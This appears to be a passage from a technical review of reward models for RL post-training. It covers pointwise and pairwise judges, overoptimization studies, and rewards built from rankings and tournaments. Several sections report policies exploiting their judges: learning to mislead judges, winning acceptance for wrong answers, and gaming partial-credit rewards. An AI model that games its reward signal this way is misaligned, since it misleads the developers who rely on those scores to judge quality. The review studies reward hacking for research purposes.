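Song and colleagues train a pointwise model from preference pairs to make its written scores comparable, whereas the repairs so far leave the judge's behaviour unchanged. In the version of IRPM that worked best, a critique of the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the average of the rejected response's scores, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected response. When raters called the preferred response "much better" rather than "better", the margin must be more than one point. Using preference strength in this way raised average accuracy by 1.1 points.

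Song and colleagues tried rewarding the model directly for the size of the gap, using a smooth reward that kept growing as the preferred response's score pulled further ahead. The spread of the scores increased throughout training until the model collapsed. They measured this increase but didn't separately test the two causes they propose for it: the model could always get more reward by exaggerating the gap between responses it had already ranked correctly, and GRPO's rescaling reinforced the exaggeration. The successful version mainly rewards the right order, so its training doesn't guarantee that a two-point gap means twice the difference in quality of a one-point gap.

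IRPM gave up little accuracy by judging responses separately. Song and colleagues trained three kinds of model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise generative | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM (pointwise generative) | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

Reinforcement learning with IRPM, on questions from the web without their answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with Reward Reasoning Model or the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. RM-R1 did better than IRPM with single scores, but averaging four scores put IRPM ahead with the same amount of computation. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% of a policy that had learned from the correct answers.

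A pointwise model needs only one judgement per response, which saves time during training. IRPM took 210 seconds per training step to judge the responses, and the whole reinforcement learning run took 47 hours. RM-R1 took 560 seconds per step and 108 hours overall, while a discriminative model took 133 seconds per step and 38 hours overall.

These results show that written scores can train a policy well without any comparison between responses. They are weaker evidence that IRPM recovers a lost advantage over discriminative models, because the scalar model in the policy experiment was older and had a different base model and training data. The questions also had right answers, which a judge can work out, so the gains may not carry over to open-ended chat, where *RRC* found most of the ranking advantage missing.

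## What happens when the policy learns to exploit its reward model?

Well-spaced rewards don't help when the reward model scores a response wrongly, and reinforcement learning tends to lead the policy to such responses. A benchmark contains a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training generates new ones at every step and repeats whatever earned a high score. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common.

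Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly and the remaining one far too high. On a benchmark of response pairs, this flaw would lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. But a policy that generates eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts will produce about eight overrated ones. If the other seven responses to the same prompt have equal scores, GRPO gives the overrated response an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each. After enough of these updates, responses of the overrated kind could make up most of the policy's output. The reward model would then score most responses incorrectly, though its benchmark accuracy would not have changed.

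The training reward keeps rising while quality by a more trusted measure stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. A reward model's average accuracy does little to predict this, because a policy can exploit a single weakness even if the model is accurate on average. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit reward models. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but several did worse than chance in particular categories, and one was right on only 21.4% of pairs in its worst category.

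### A stand-in for people

Having people rate the policy's responses throughout training would be the most direct way to detect overoptimization, but it is expensive. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels preference pairs, and a proxy reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model also scores the policy's responses, but those scores aren't used in training.

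Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root and add the effect of the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy's average gain in true reward then has an upper limit:

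gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the brackets comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

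If pM is 1,000, the data can support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and increasing K beyond about 7.6 can't raise this limit. With a thousand times as much data, the limit rises only to 5.4σ. The formula explains only a plateau in the gold reward. The gold reward falls because the policy exploits the proxy's errors once it has used up what the proxy learned correctly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. They changed the policy by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting its responses, so the close fit may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

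### Judges that reason and judges that don't

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) used the same design to compare generative judges with and without written reasoning. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and it scored responses from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 examples.

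The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

so that an error of one point cost about 0.01 and an error of nine points cost the entire reward.

Each judge's expected rating then served as the reward for training policies with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and up to 1,200 steps. The starting policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

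After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges performed similarly on a static test of agreement with gpt-oss-120b. The 14B non-reasoning judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge had 85.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

In training, most policies trained with non-reasoning judges of every size eventually earned the maximum reward from their judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score before it. The team tried KL penalties of four strengths with the 14B judge, and none prevented the collapse, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier findings on such penalties. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, by contrast, gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Among the reasoning judges, only the smallest, at 1.7B,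 trained policies whose gold scores eventually fell.

The high-scoring policies had learned to mislead judges, so their gold scores did not show real quality.

Scores were also inflated on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6 on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2. A high win rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of quality when the policy has trained for a long time against a similar judge.

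### What made the difference?

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training method and how long they reasoned. The table lists each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b and how gold scores changed for the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Fell as with non-reasoning judges |
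| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Fell as with non-reasoning judges |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The rubrics, lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still collapsed. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores.

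If we measure success by gold scores, the static test here understated the benefit of reasoning, contrary to the usual complaint about generative judges.

But the same results could also mean that the reasoning judges were better substitutes for gpt-oss-120b without being better judges of quality. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses. The gold score rises when a policy exploits a weakness that the training judge shares with gpt-oss-120b, and falls when the weakness is the training judge's alone. Human ratings of the policies at several stages of training could show how much of the early rise reflected better quality.

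The team repeated the comparison with pairwise judges built from Qwen3-8B. A response's reward was the share of the other seven responses in its group that it beat. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again overoptimized, while the one trained with the reasoning judge again earned high gold scores by similar means. This time the static test showed a clear difference between the judges. The reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%, so the non-reasoning judge made almost twice as many errors. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise judges, and the team tried only one starting policy.

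### An opposite result in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate on static tests but usually trained worse policies. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that picked the better of two stories without reasoning. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels, some with supervised learning to name the better story directly and others with reinforcement learning alone to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

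Each policy learned through online DPO, writing two new stories per prompt for the judge to choose between. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Since DPO uses only the judge's choice, problems in converting judgements to numbers can't explain the reversal.

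Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460 while the training judge's rating of the policy kept rising. A 4B reasoning judge was also a worse trainer after 300 steps of its own training than after 250, even though its accuracy had risen from 79.2% to 82.3%.

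These findings conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they first appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement alone, and Liu and colleagues also found that such judges led to overoptimization. In both studies, the best-performing judges worked the same way as the gold judge, having imitated its reasoning if it reasoned and answering directly if it did. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the non-reasoning judges may owe part of their advantage to preferences they share with the gold judge.

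A small check adds to this doubt. A different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the policies' best stories in two of the eight settings. It picked those from the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. A policy could also get high gold ratings despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's policy at its peak began with the same line.

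### When acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't

Mathematics avoids the problem of a fallible gold judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Eight judges from several model families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, saw a problem and a solution but not the correct answer. They judged whether the solution was right by answering "Yes" or "No" without written reasoning, and the reward came from the log-odds of "Yes".

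Wang recorded how often the judge accepted the policy's answers to held-out problems for 11 of the study's 12 combinations of judge and policy. The acceptance rate rose after training in all 11, but accuracy on these problems hardly improved. The largest average gain at any point was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error, and accuracy fell steeply with several judges.

Wang used AUC to measure how well each judge separated right from wrong answers before training. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The table covers the seven judges used to train the 0.5B policy, which started at 33% accuracy. Each judge's acceptance threshold was the score at which it initially accepted 80% of right answers.

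| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

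Judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply, where depth is the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. AUC is a kind of ranking accuracy, so ranking accuracy did help predict the damage in this study, perhaps because Wang measured AUC on the starting policy's own answers. But it left much unexplained, since Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 8B had nearly the same AUC but ended ten points apart.

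Even the best judge in the table accepted plausible solutions with simple mistakes. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted this answer with a score of 0.82. A judge that wrote out the sum might have caught the mistake, but the study didn't include one.

Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers, to check whether the training recipe could improve accuracy at all. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems, so its accuracy stayed flat under the judges because of the rewards they gave. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may be only weak evidence against them. Its steep falls in accuracy are still evidence against them.

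Accuracy on the training samples could have misled a developer. It rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations, but in the four that Wang checked, the policy was mostly giving its most probable answers more consistently, and those answers had hardly improved.

Wang also tested whether a judge is harder to exploit when it is much more capable than the policy. In both comparisons planned to test this, the policy exploited the judge sooner when the capability gap was larger. With only 12 combinations of judge and policy, however, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's AUC. The models were small, each combination had two to four runs, and the pattern may differ for larger judges or ones that reason.

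### Do generative models resist exploitation better?

A common argument for generative reward models is that they are harder to exploit. *Think-RM* describes Bradley-Terry models as prone to overfitting and reward hacking, and generative models as more robust to unfamiliar data. But a reward model can be accurate on unfamiliar data and still be exploited by a policy that is searching for its mistakes.

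*GRAM* comes closest to testing reward exploitation directly. Wang and colleagues scored responses with a proxy model trained on the same kind of data as the reward models and an "oracle" model trained on separate preference data that matched the test prompts. They increased n from 1 to 244 in best-of-n sampling, and the discriminative models chose responses with high proxy scores but lower oracle scores. For the baseline models, oracle scores began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 3, which corresponds to choosing among about 54 responses. GRAM largely avoided this decline.

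The difference was clearer in PPO. With the baselines, oracle scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose, but with GRAM both rose. This is consistent with GRAM's higher win rates after PPO. But the baselines included ordinary generative models, so a generative output wasn't enough to prevent overoptimization. GRAM's extra training on unlabelled responses is a more likely reason for its advantage. The oracle was itself only an 8-billion-parameter discriminative model, and a policy can learn to raise its oracle score without producing responses that people judge to be better.

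*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points the other way. It tested verifiers, models that check whether a mathematical answer is correct, against simple attacks. The generative verifiers were highly vulnerable, generally more so than the discriminative ones. In reinforcement learning, a policy exploited one of the generative verifiers but not the most robust discriminative one. However, the paper calls a verifier discriminative if it gives its decision without reasoning, which would include a language model that only writes "Yes" or "No". The result is therefore evidence that written reasoning can create weaknesses, rather than evidence for scalar models.

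Omitting the reasoning does not reliably prevent exploitation either. Policies exploited the judges in Wang's study, all of which answered directly, and the non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' study.

More detailed rewards can also give a policy more to exploit. *FAPO* (2025) used a generative reward model to find the first mistake in a solution and rewarded the policy for the proportion of steps before it. The policy improved faster at first than one without this reward, but then stalled as it learned to raise the proportion without solving more problems. Finer rewards can fix saturated or tied scores, but they help only if the policy has no easier way to earn the extra credit than by solving more problems.

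None of these studies trained a scalar and a generative reward model of the same size on the same data and had people rate the resulting policies throughout training. On current evidence, whether a reward model is generative is a poor predictor of how well it resists exploitation. Its size and how it was trained to judge seem to matter more.

Larger judges are usually harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues found this for scalar models, and in Wang's study the larger judge in each family was exploited less severely. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 combinations of judge type, judge size and policy size. Each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for non-reasoning judges and 116 for reasoning ones. With a 4B policy, the 14B non-reasoning judge did best, so it can help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains. But the 8B reasoning judge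 did slightly better than the 14B one, and in *HARVE* a 20B scalar model was easier to exploit in most categories than several much smaller ones.

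## Can rewards built from rankings recover the advantage?

A pairwise judge may rank responses well even though its probabilities make poor rewards. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues therefore use the judge only to pick the better of two responses, and they reward each response based on how many comparisons it wins. This method can't correct a judge that picks the wrong response. It also doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the judge, as Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale showed in their pairwise experiment, which used the same kind of reward.

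### Counting wins within a group

Self-competitive ranking, one of the two methods in *RRC*, compares every response in a group with every other one.

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt (eight in the main experiments).
2. The judge compares every pair, with the two responses in random positions.
3. Each response earns a fixed amount, 0.1, for every win.
4. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages as usual.

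Suppose a group contains responses A, B, C and D. If A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. But the verdicts can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A, B and C also beat D, each of them has two wins.

| Response | Wins, consistent verdicts | Advantage | Wins, cycle | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.58 |
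| B | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 2 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.73 |

With the cycle, training encourages A, B and C equally and strongly discourages D. That seems a sensible way to handle contradictory verdicts, but Wang and colleagues treat cycles as errors and repair them.

The repair has the judge compare each pair of responses eight times, and the majority decides which response wins. Say A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, C beats A by 5 to 3, and D loses every vote. The Kemeny rule, from voting theory, selects the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Among A, B and C, the order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 of the 24 votes, while the next best order, C, A, B, contradicts 10.

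Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so the team uses a fast shortcut that doesn't always find the best order. It accepts verdicts from most to least one-sided, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. In the example, it accepts D's three defeats, then A over B, then B over C. The last two verdicts put A above C, so it discards the 5–3 verdict for C over A.

Each response's reward then depends on how many others rank below it, which brings the counts back to 3, 2, 1 and 0. C's advantage falls from 0.58 to −0.45, although C won most of the votes comparing it with A. If A, B and C are equally good, the repair has created differences that the votes barely support. The repair still seems to help overall. Without it, the policy's AlpacaEval2 score was 0.6 points lower with the 3B reward model and 1.9 points lower with the 8B one.

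### Counting wins over fixed anchors

Anchor-guided ranking, the other method in *RRC*, compares sampled responses with anchor responses instead of with each other, so the comparisons can't form cycles that need repair. Before training, a fixed reference policy generates eight anchors for each prompt. The judge then compares every sampled response with every anchor, and the response earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats. Here too, eight votes can decide each comparison.

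Anchor wins can be unevenly spaced. If four responses beat 7, 6, 6 and 1 of the eight anchors, their advantages are 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. Training encourages the two middle responses because they did nearly as well as the best one. If the rewards were group wins instead, with no ties, at least one of the two would have a negative advantage.

Wang and colleagues prefer anchors from a fixed policy because they provide a constant standard. With group wins, the average in a group of eight is always 3.5 wins per response, however good the policy becomes, so developers can't use the training reward to track progress.

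A fixed standard can also become too easy. With a single anchor, a policy that wins 97% of the time gets no signal from 78% of its groups of eight responses. With eight anchors, that share would fall to about 14% if the verdicts were independent. Verdicts about the same response are not really independent, so the true figure would be higher, but extra anchors should still postpone the problem.

### Results

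The table shows results for the Llama policy that reasons before answering, with 8B reward models. The first two rows are the baselines from the earlier comparison of discriminative and generative rewards.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 h |
| Preference-token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 h |
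| Group wins | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 h |
| Group wins, eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 h |
| Anchor wins | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 h |
| Anchor wins, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 h |

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3B reward models, with policies that answer without reasoning, and with a Qwen policy, giving 30 comparisons across the five benchmarks. Even without voting, group wins beat the preference-token probability in 29 of the 30, by an average of 2.8 points, and anchor wins beat it in all 30, by an average of 3.9. The probability had led the discriminative score by only 0.6 points on average. Each policy was trained only once, but results this consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance.

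Training on probabilities lowered the policy's MMLU-Redux score from 55.4, its level before reinforcement learning, to 51.4. Most of the ranking methods' gain came from reversing this loss. Anchor wins brought the score back to 55.4, and voting brought it 1.5 points higher.

With probabilities as the reward, the 8B reward model trained worse Llama policies than the 3B one on three of the five benchmarks. The ranking methods also remove this oddity. The 8B model led in all ten comparisons with group wins and in nine of ten with anchor wins. Apparently the 8B model was already the better judge, but converting its verdicts into probabilities hid this.

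Ranking takes more queries than a single comparison with a reference, so Wang and colleagues also tested the older approach with more judgements, using 3B reward models and the reasoning policy.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Majority-voted verdicts | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Group wins | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
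| Anchor wins | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The ranking methods lead on all four benchmarks, so extra computation can't explain their whole advantage. The amount of computation isn't matched exactly, because group wins take 28 comparisons per prompt and anchor wins take 64, while each baseline has only one score. Still, extra queries seem to help more when they add new opponents than when they repeat the same comparison. Seven or eight opponents can separate a group of responses into many levels, while a majority verdict against one reference can only divide it into winners and losers.

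### Do win counts measure margins?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to win counts, which they say preserve both the order of the responses and the margins between them. They argue that a much better response should beat more competitors and so earn a larger reward.

But when the verdicts form a strict order, neighbours in the ranking always differ by exactly one win, even if the four essays being ranked have true qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0.

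| Quality | Advantage from true quality | Wins | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.61 | 3 | 1.34 |
| 8.9 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 8.8 | 0.54 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 2.0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The third essay is almost as good as the best, but training on win counts makes it less probable. Any four essays in a strict order would get the same win counts. With eight responses, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, even if all eight are equally good and the judge's preferences are noise.

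Rewards built from rankings can reflect the margins between responses if the judge is less certain about close pairs. If it prefers the better of two close responses only 60% of the time, but nearly always prefers the better of two very different ones, then the close responses will have similar average win counts over many groups. Voting removes much of this information. With eight votes and ties broken at random, a response preferred 60% of the time wins the majority 71% of the time, and one preferred 80% of the time wins it 97% of the time. Cycle repair removes more, because it turns tied win counts into a strict order.

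Adding votes (and, for group wins, cycle repair) improved 56 of the 60 scores that Wang and colleagues report for the two methods. Voting should have reduced the gains if they came mainly from margins. This suggests that the ranking methods work mainly because they give a more reliable order, and that evenly spaced rewards do less harm than the distorted spacing of saturated probabilities. That is an inference, because *RRC* has no experiment that varies margin and order separately. The explanation also fits group wins better than anchor wins, whose counts can be uneven.

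*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and a larger Qwen model as the judge. One version of the reward was the share of comparisons within its group that a response won, counting a tie as half a win. Another kept only the order of these shares and spaced the rewards evenly. Two more used scores the judge gave each response separately. The last column shows results from the same experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

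| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average | Average, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group wins | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 48.0 |
| Order of group wins | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 47.7 |
| Separate scores | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 38.3 |
| Order of separate scores | 62.6 | 31.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 34.9 |

Discarding the spacing of win shares within each group lowered scores by only 0.3 or 0.4 points on average. The test is limited because the two rewards differ only in groups with ties or cycles. In all other groups, win shares are already evenly spaced. Still, any margin information in those ties and cycles improved scores only slightly.

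Comparing responses instead of scoring them separately made a much larger difference: 7 points with one policy and about 10 with the other. Most of this difference comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which also compare pairs of answers. Shen and colleagues also used the same model as the training judge and the benchmark judge. On WildBench and WritingBench, group wins beat separate scores by only 0.4 and 1.0 points with the Qwen3 policy. The averages therefore probably exaggerate how much the policies improved. *RRC* is less open to this objection, because GPT-5 judged its final head-to-head tests and the gains were just as clear on WildBench, which scores each answer by itself.

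### When the size of a win matters

Wang and colleagues found that results were stable when a response earned between 0.05 and 0.5 per win and got gradually worse above 1. They suggest that large values amplify noise and disturb the normalization. But GRPO cancels any change of scale, so large values couldn't do this if wins were the only source of reward.

A more likely reason is that policies that reason before answering also receive a format reward, which is 1 if the response uses the required structure and 0 otherwise. Suppose A has three wins but the wrong format, while B, C and D have the right format.

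| Response | Reward at 0.1 per win | Advantage | Reward at 10 per win | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong format) | 0.3 | −1.70 | 30 | 1.31 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.85 | 21 | 0.48 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.57 | 11 | −0.44 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.28 | 1 | −1.36 |

If each win adds 0.1 to the reward, the model learns the format first, because even seven wins add only 0.7. The format has little effect on the reward when each win adds 10. Once every response in a group has the right format, the amount per win no longer matters.

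### Does ranking help scalar models too?

Developers can also rank responses with a discriminative model by sorting its eight scores and assigning rewards from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest, which takes no extra queries. Wang and colleagues never trained a policy on such rewards. They also left discriminative models out of the test with matched computation because these models can't make repeated judgements. Their results therefore show that ranking is a better way to use a generative model, but some of the benefit might come from spacing the rewards evenly, which developers could do with any reward model.

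Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested even spacing in *GOPO* with scalar reward models, mostly a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Their method, group ordinal policy optimization, ranks the responses in a group by score and assigns advantages in equal steps from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on summarizing posts and on chat, and GPT-5 chose the better of the two policies' answers. The table gives the average win rate over all the checkpoints and sampling temperatures tested; 50% means no difference.

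| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% |

Ranking helped scalar models a little, more clearly for summaries than for chat. The ranked version also trained faster, reaching GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, although the reward model itself computed that reward.

Part of the speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages always have a mean square of 1, but with a group of G responses the fixed range from 2 to −2 gives a mean square of

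4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for the groups of eight in the experiment. Choi and colleagues show that the random part of the gradient grows in the same proportion, so its typical length is about 31% greater. They connect this with the policy's faster movement away from its starting point. An optimizer that rescales gradients would offset some of the difference, but a run of GRPO with advantages 31% larger would have been a fairer baseline.

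Sorting scores doesn't always help. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the ranked version of separate scores did worse than the unranked one with both policies. The judge also scored differently in the two versions, with the ranked one combining a score for each criterion and the unranked one using a single overall score. The two papers suggest that spacing rewards evenly brings only a small and unreliable gain on its own. Generative models can add an order based on direct comparison, which a sorted list of separate scores lacks.

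### Tournaments

Comparing every pair takes much more computation as groups grow, so several teams have tried to get a similar order with fewer comparisons. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for open-ended work such as planning trips and writing research reports. When they repeatedly scored an agent's attempts at one task, the random variation in an attempt's score was about as large as the spread of scores across the group. GRPO would then reinforce noise about as strongly as real differences.

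Their solution is a seeded knockout tournament. The policy writes one response by greedy decoding and samples the rest. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one and scores both, which gives a provisional ranking for seeding. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, with the losers dropping out. The final ranking is by the round each response reaches, with ties broken by average score. The best response gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between.

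Zhang and colleagues compared this with four other formats on Open-Travel, a set of 250 planning tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 16.4% of comparisons with a baseline agent. The number of matches is for a group of eight.

| Format | Matches | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor (the greedy response) | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (responses with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
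| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

All five formats space the rewards evenly, so differences between them come from how well they order the responses. The win rates rose with the number of matches, though the seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair while using half as many matches. With 250 tasks, however, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the ranking of the formats could be due to chance.

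A single anchor did worst here, whereas anchors matched or beat group wins in *RRC*. The number of anchors may explain the difference, since comparing each response with one anchor doesn't show how two similar responses compare with each other. *RRC* used eight anchors, and its results improved as the team added more, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With 256 anchors, the scores levelled off or fell slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to anchors too alike to add information.

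In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains over a GRPO baseline that scored each response separately. The seeded knockout won 41.8% of comparisons on Open-Travel, against 16.4% for GRPO. On a set of research tasks it won 64.3% against 25.2%, and on three writing benchmarks it averaged 80.3 against 73.6. The agent tasks don't isolate the effect of ranking, because the tournament judge read the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the GRPO judge read only the final answers. On the research tasks, the GRPO policy also produced a valid answer only 17% of the time, against 99% for the tournament policy, and the win rates exclude the failures.

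*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler knockouts and repeats them. It pairs eight research reports at random, and each winner earns a point and advances. After one tournament, the champion has 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four none. The resulting advantages are 2.02, 1.07, 0.12, 0.12 and four of −0.83, so the winner receives more emphasis than it would with evenly spaced rewards. A single tournament depends a good deal on luck. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and finishing with no points. Repeating the draw and adding up the points reduces this effect.

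The team ran the tournament with pairs and with groups of four, each with one to eight repeats, for ten settings in all. The best setting scored 55.1 on Deep Research Bench after two passes through the data, compared with 50.6 for comparing every pair. But choosing the best of ten favours the tournament. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the full comparison. Their scores ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 and did not improve steadily with more repeats. With pairs and three repeats, the score fell from 52.3 after the first pass to 47.8 after the second. Each score comes from one training run, so much of this variation may be chance. GDPO, which scores reports separately on each criterion and normalizes the criteria one by one, reached 50.7 without any comparisons.

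### Choosing a single anchor

If developers can use only one anchor, its quality matters. In the ByteDance experiments, Xu and colleagues varied how they picked the anchor for each prompt, using a scalar reward model to choose among answers from the starting policy.

| Anchor | Overall score of a smaller policy |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
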